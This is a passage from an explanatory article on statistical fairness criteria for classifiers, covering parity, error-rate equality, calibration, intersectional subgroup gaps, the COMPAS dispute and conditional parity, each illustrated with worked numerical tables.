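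According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check equivalent to parity for organisations that use profiles to choose whom to investigate, but does not explicitly mention error rates. Researchers used the same check to study how the government chose which students' grants to inspect. Bargh and colleagues recommend looking for differences in base rates before relying on such results, even if nobody knows each person's true class.

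Allowing a tolerance reduces the conflict. In the row with equal error rates, the gap is (0.333 − 0.10) × (0.70 − 0.30), or about 0.093, so that classifier is ε-fair at a tolerance of 0.10. But a better classifier that selected 90% of those who would repay and 10% of the others would have a gap of 0.19, which exceeds that tolerance.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that parity in average risk scores is impossible if the scores are calibrated and the groups have different base rates. Calibration means that, in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 turn out to be positive, and so on for every score. Each group's average score therefore equals its base rate.

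With more than two classes, equal error rates and equal outcome rates do not always conflict. Grazioso and colleagues prove that a classifier can have both and still carry some information about the true class. Suppose a triage system makes the same errors in both groups, as follows.

| Assigned class | Truly routine | Truly urgent | Truly emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
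| Urgent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Emergency | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Suppose the base rates for routine, urgent and emergency are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 in group A, and 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in group B. A group's outcome rates are the sum of the columns, each multiplied by the group's base rate for that class. The rate for "routine" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 in group A and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40 in group B. Both groups also have a rate of 0.20 for "urgent" and 0.40 for "emergency", so the gap is zero for every class.

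This works because the middle column is the average of the other two. Group A has 0.2 fewer urgent patients than group B, and 0.1 more in each of the outer classes, and the classifier's treatment of these extra patients averages out to its treatment of the missing ones. In matrix notation, if M is the table of error rates and p_A and p_B are the lists of base rates, the condition is

M(p_A − p_B) = 0

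The difference in base rates lies in the null space of M. With two classes, this is possible only if the columns of M are identical, so the classifier is again a lottery whose outcomes don't depend on the true class. With three classes, a classifier can meet this condition and still be informative about some distinctions, though not others.

Truly urgent patients in the example get the label "urgent" 20% of the time, no more often than anyone else. A similar problem always arises with three classes. The class with the largest difference in base rates must have a column that is a weighted average of the other two, so the classifier cannot recognise that class reliably. For the bone scans, the column for healthy patients would have to be 40% of the column for low density plus 60% of the column for osteoporosis. For at least one of these two conditions, the hospital would then have to call patients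 "normal" at least as often as it did healthy people.

Grazioso and colleagues expect such a coincidence to be extremely rare without deliberate intervention, because the base rates come from the population while the error rates vary from one training run to the next. A third group makes it rarer still. Unless its base rates lie on the same line as those of the first two, a three-class system can meet both conditions only by assigning outcomes by lottery. The exception therefore corrects the mathematics, but most offices cannot use it to meet both conditions.

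Defenders of parity can reply that the other criteria also conflict with one another. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally cannot have equal error rates and also make equally reliable predictions for each group. Grazioso and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, the risk tool used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and found that the tool had given a higher-risk rating to Black people almost twice as often as to white people. The company behind the tool answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well in both groups, and both claims can be true. Equal error rates are the better test when the labels are reliable and the harm comes from mistakes. If the labels are past decisions by biased officials, equal error rates show only that the classifier agrees with those officials equally often in each group.

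### Combinations of attributes

Even where equal rates are the right aim, an auditor may compare the wrong groups. Suppose 1,000 people apply for housing and 200 get a permanent place, as follows.

| | Black applicants | White applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 of 50 | 100 of 450 | 100 of 500 |
| Men | 20 of 50 | 80 of 450 | 100 of 500 |
| All | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 200 of 1,000 |

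Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants can all get places at a rate of 20% even when no Black woman gets one and 40% of Black men do. An auditor who checks sex and race separately would find no gap. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to fix a result.

The problem also arises by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for reducing gaps, including post-processing, often met the limit for each attribute but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes. An office that corrects its tool for sex alone therefore has no guarantee about how the tool treats Black women.

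This is an objection to the list of groups rather than to parity itself. In the table, crossing the attributes reveals a gap of 0.40 for permanent places, but nobody can require fairness for every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues point out that the people an imperfect classifier misjudges always form a subgroup that it treats badly. They therefore consider only subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can define from the protected attributes.

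There can still be too many of these subgroups to check one at a time. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a violation is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, but they found that ordinary regression worked well enough in practice. In the communities data set, they used it to search the subgroups that linear rules on 18 attributes could define, although they equalised false positive rates rather than outcome rates. Their measure weights each gap by the subgroup's size, so the complete exclusion of Black women in the table would count as a gap of only 0.01.

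Checking combinations of protected attributes does not help if the relevant subgroup depends on something else. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who wants to reach people with HIV but must show its advertisement equally often to people without it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with HIV have AIDS. The advertiser could show the advertisement to only those 200 of the people with HIV, and to 20% of the people without HIV. Both groups would then have a rate of 20%, and the advertiser would have reached everyone with AIDS.

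### Parity among comparable people

Some differences in outcome rates have an acceptable explanation. Conditional parity allows for this by comparing only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as qualifications or credit history. Grazioso and colleagues extend it to several classes and groups. For every class k, every pair of groups a and b, and every level r of the legitimate factor R, they require

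P(g = k | group a, R = r) = P(g = k | group b, R = r)

Conditional parity is the same as separation when the factor it conditions on is the true class. Conditioning on other factors allows for some differences between groups but not others, so conditional parity can partly answer the objection about base rates.

Suppose a city gives priority for permanent places to people who have lived there for at least five years.

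| | Share of group A | Share of group B | Permanent places in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years or more | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Less than five years | 20% | 80% | 5% |

Overall, 21% of group A and 9% of group B get a permanent place, a gap of 0.12, but there is no gap among people with the same length of residence. If the five-year rule is legitimate, it explains the whole difference. But if group B consists largely of recent immigrants, length of residence may stand in for ethnic origin, and comparing only people with the same length of residence conceals the disparity. Grazioso and colleagues warn of this risk. In the extreme case, no level of a factor contains members of both groups, so conditional parity holds automatically.

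Statistics alone cannot show whether a factor is legitimate. Hardt and colleagues prove a version of this by constructing two lending situations. In one, the score uses a feature such as the languages spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals a person's group. In the other, the score is a person's income, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. The first looks like profiling and the second like ordinary lending, but group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result for both. Access to the features helps an auditor little without also knowing what they mean or what causes what.

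Grazioso and colleagues' experiment on the Adult census data shows how easy it is to include a doubtful factor. They compared men and women separately among people born in the United States and people born elsewhere. Birthplace is convenient for testing the formula, but it would be hard to defend as a legitimate ground for different outcomes because it is close to national origin, which US employment law protects. The largest gap hardly changed, rising from 0.3228 to 0.3327.

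In the student data, the same step raised the score for combinations of gender and international status from 0.4837 to 0.7090. This increase is weak evidence of a larger disparity, because some comparisons now include even fewer people.

An office that relies on conditional parity should therefore explain why the factor matters to the decision, and publish the overall gap beside the conditional one. In the residence example, readers would see an overall gap of 0.12 and a conditional gap of zero, and could judge whether five years in the city is a good reason for the difference.
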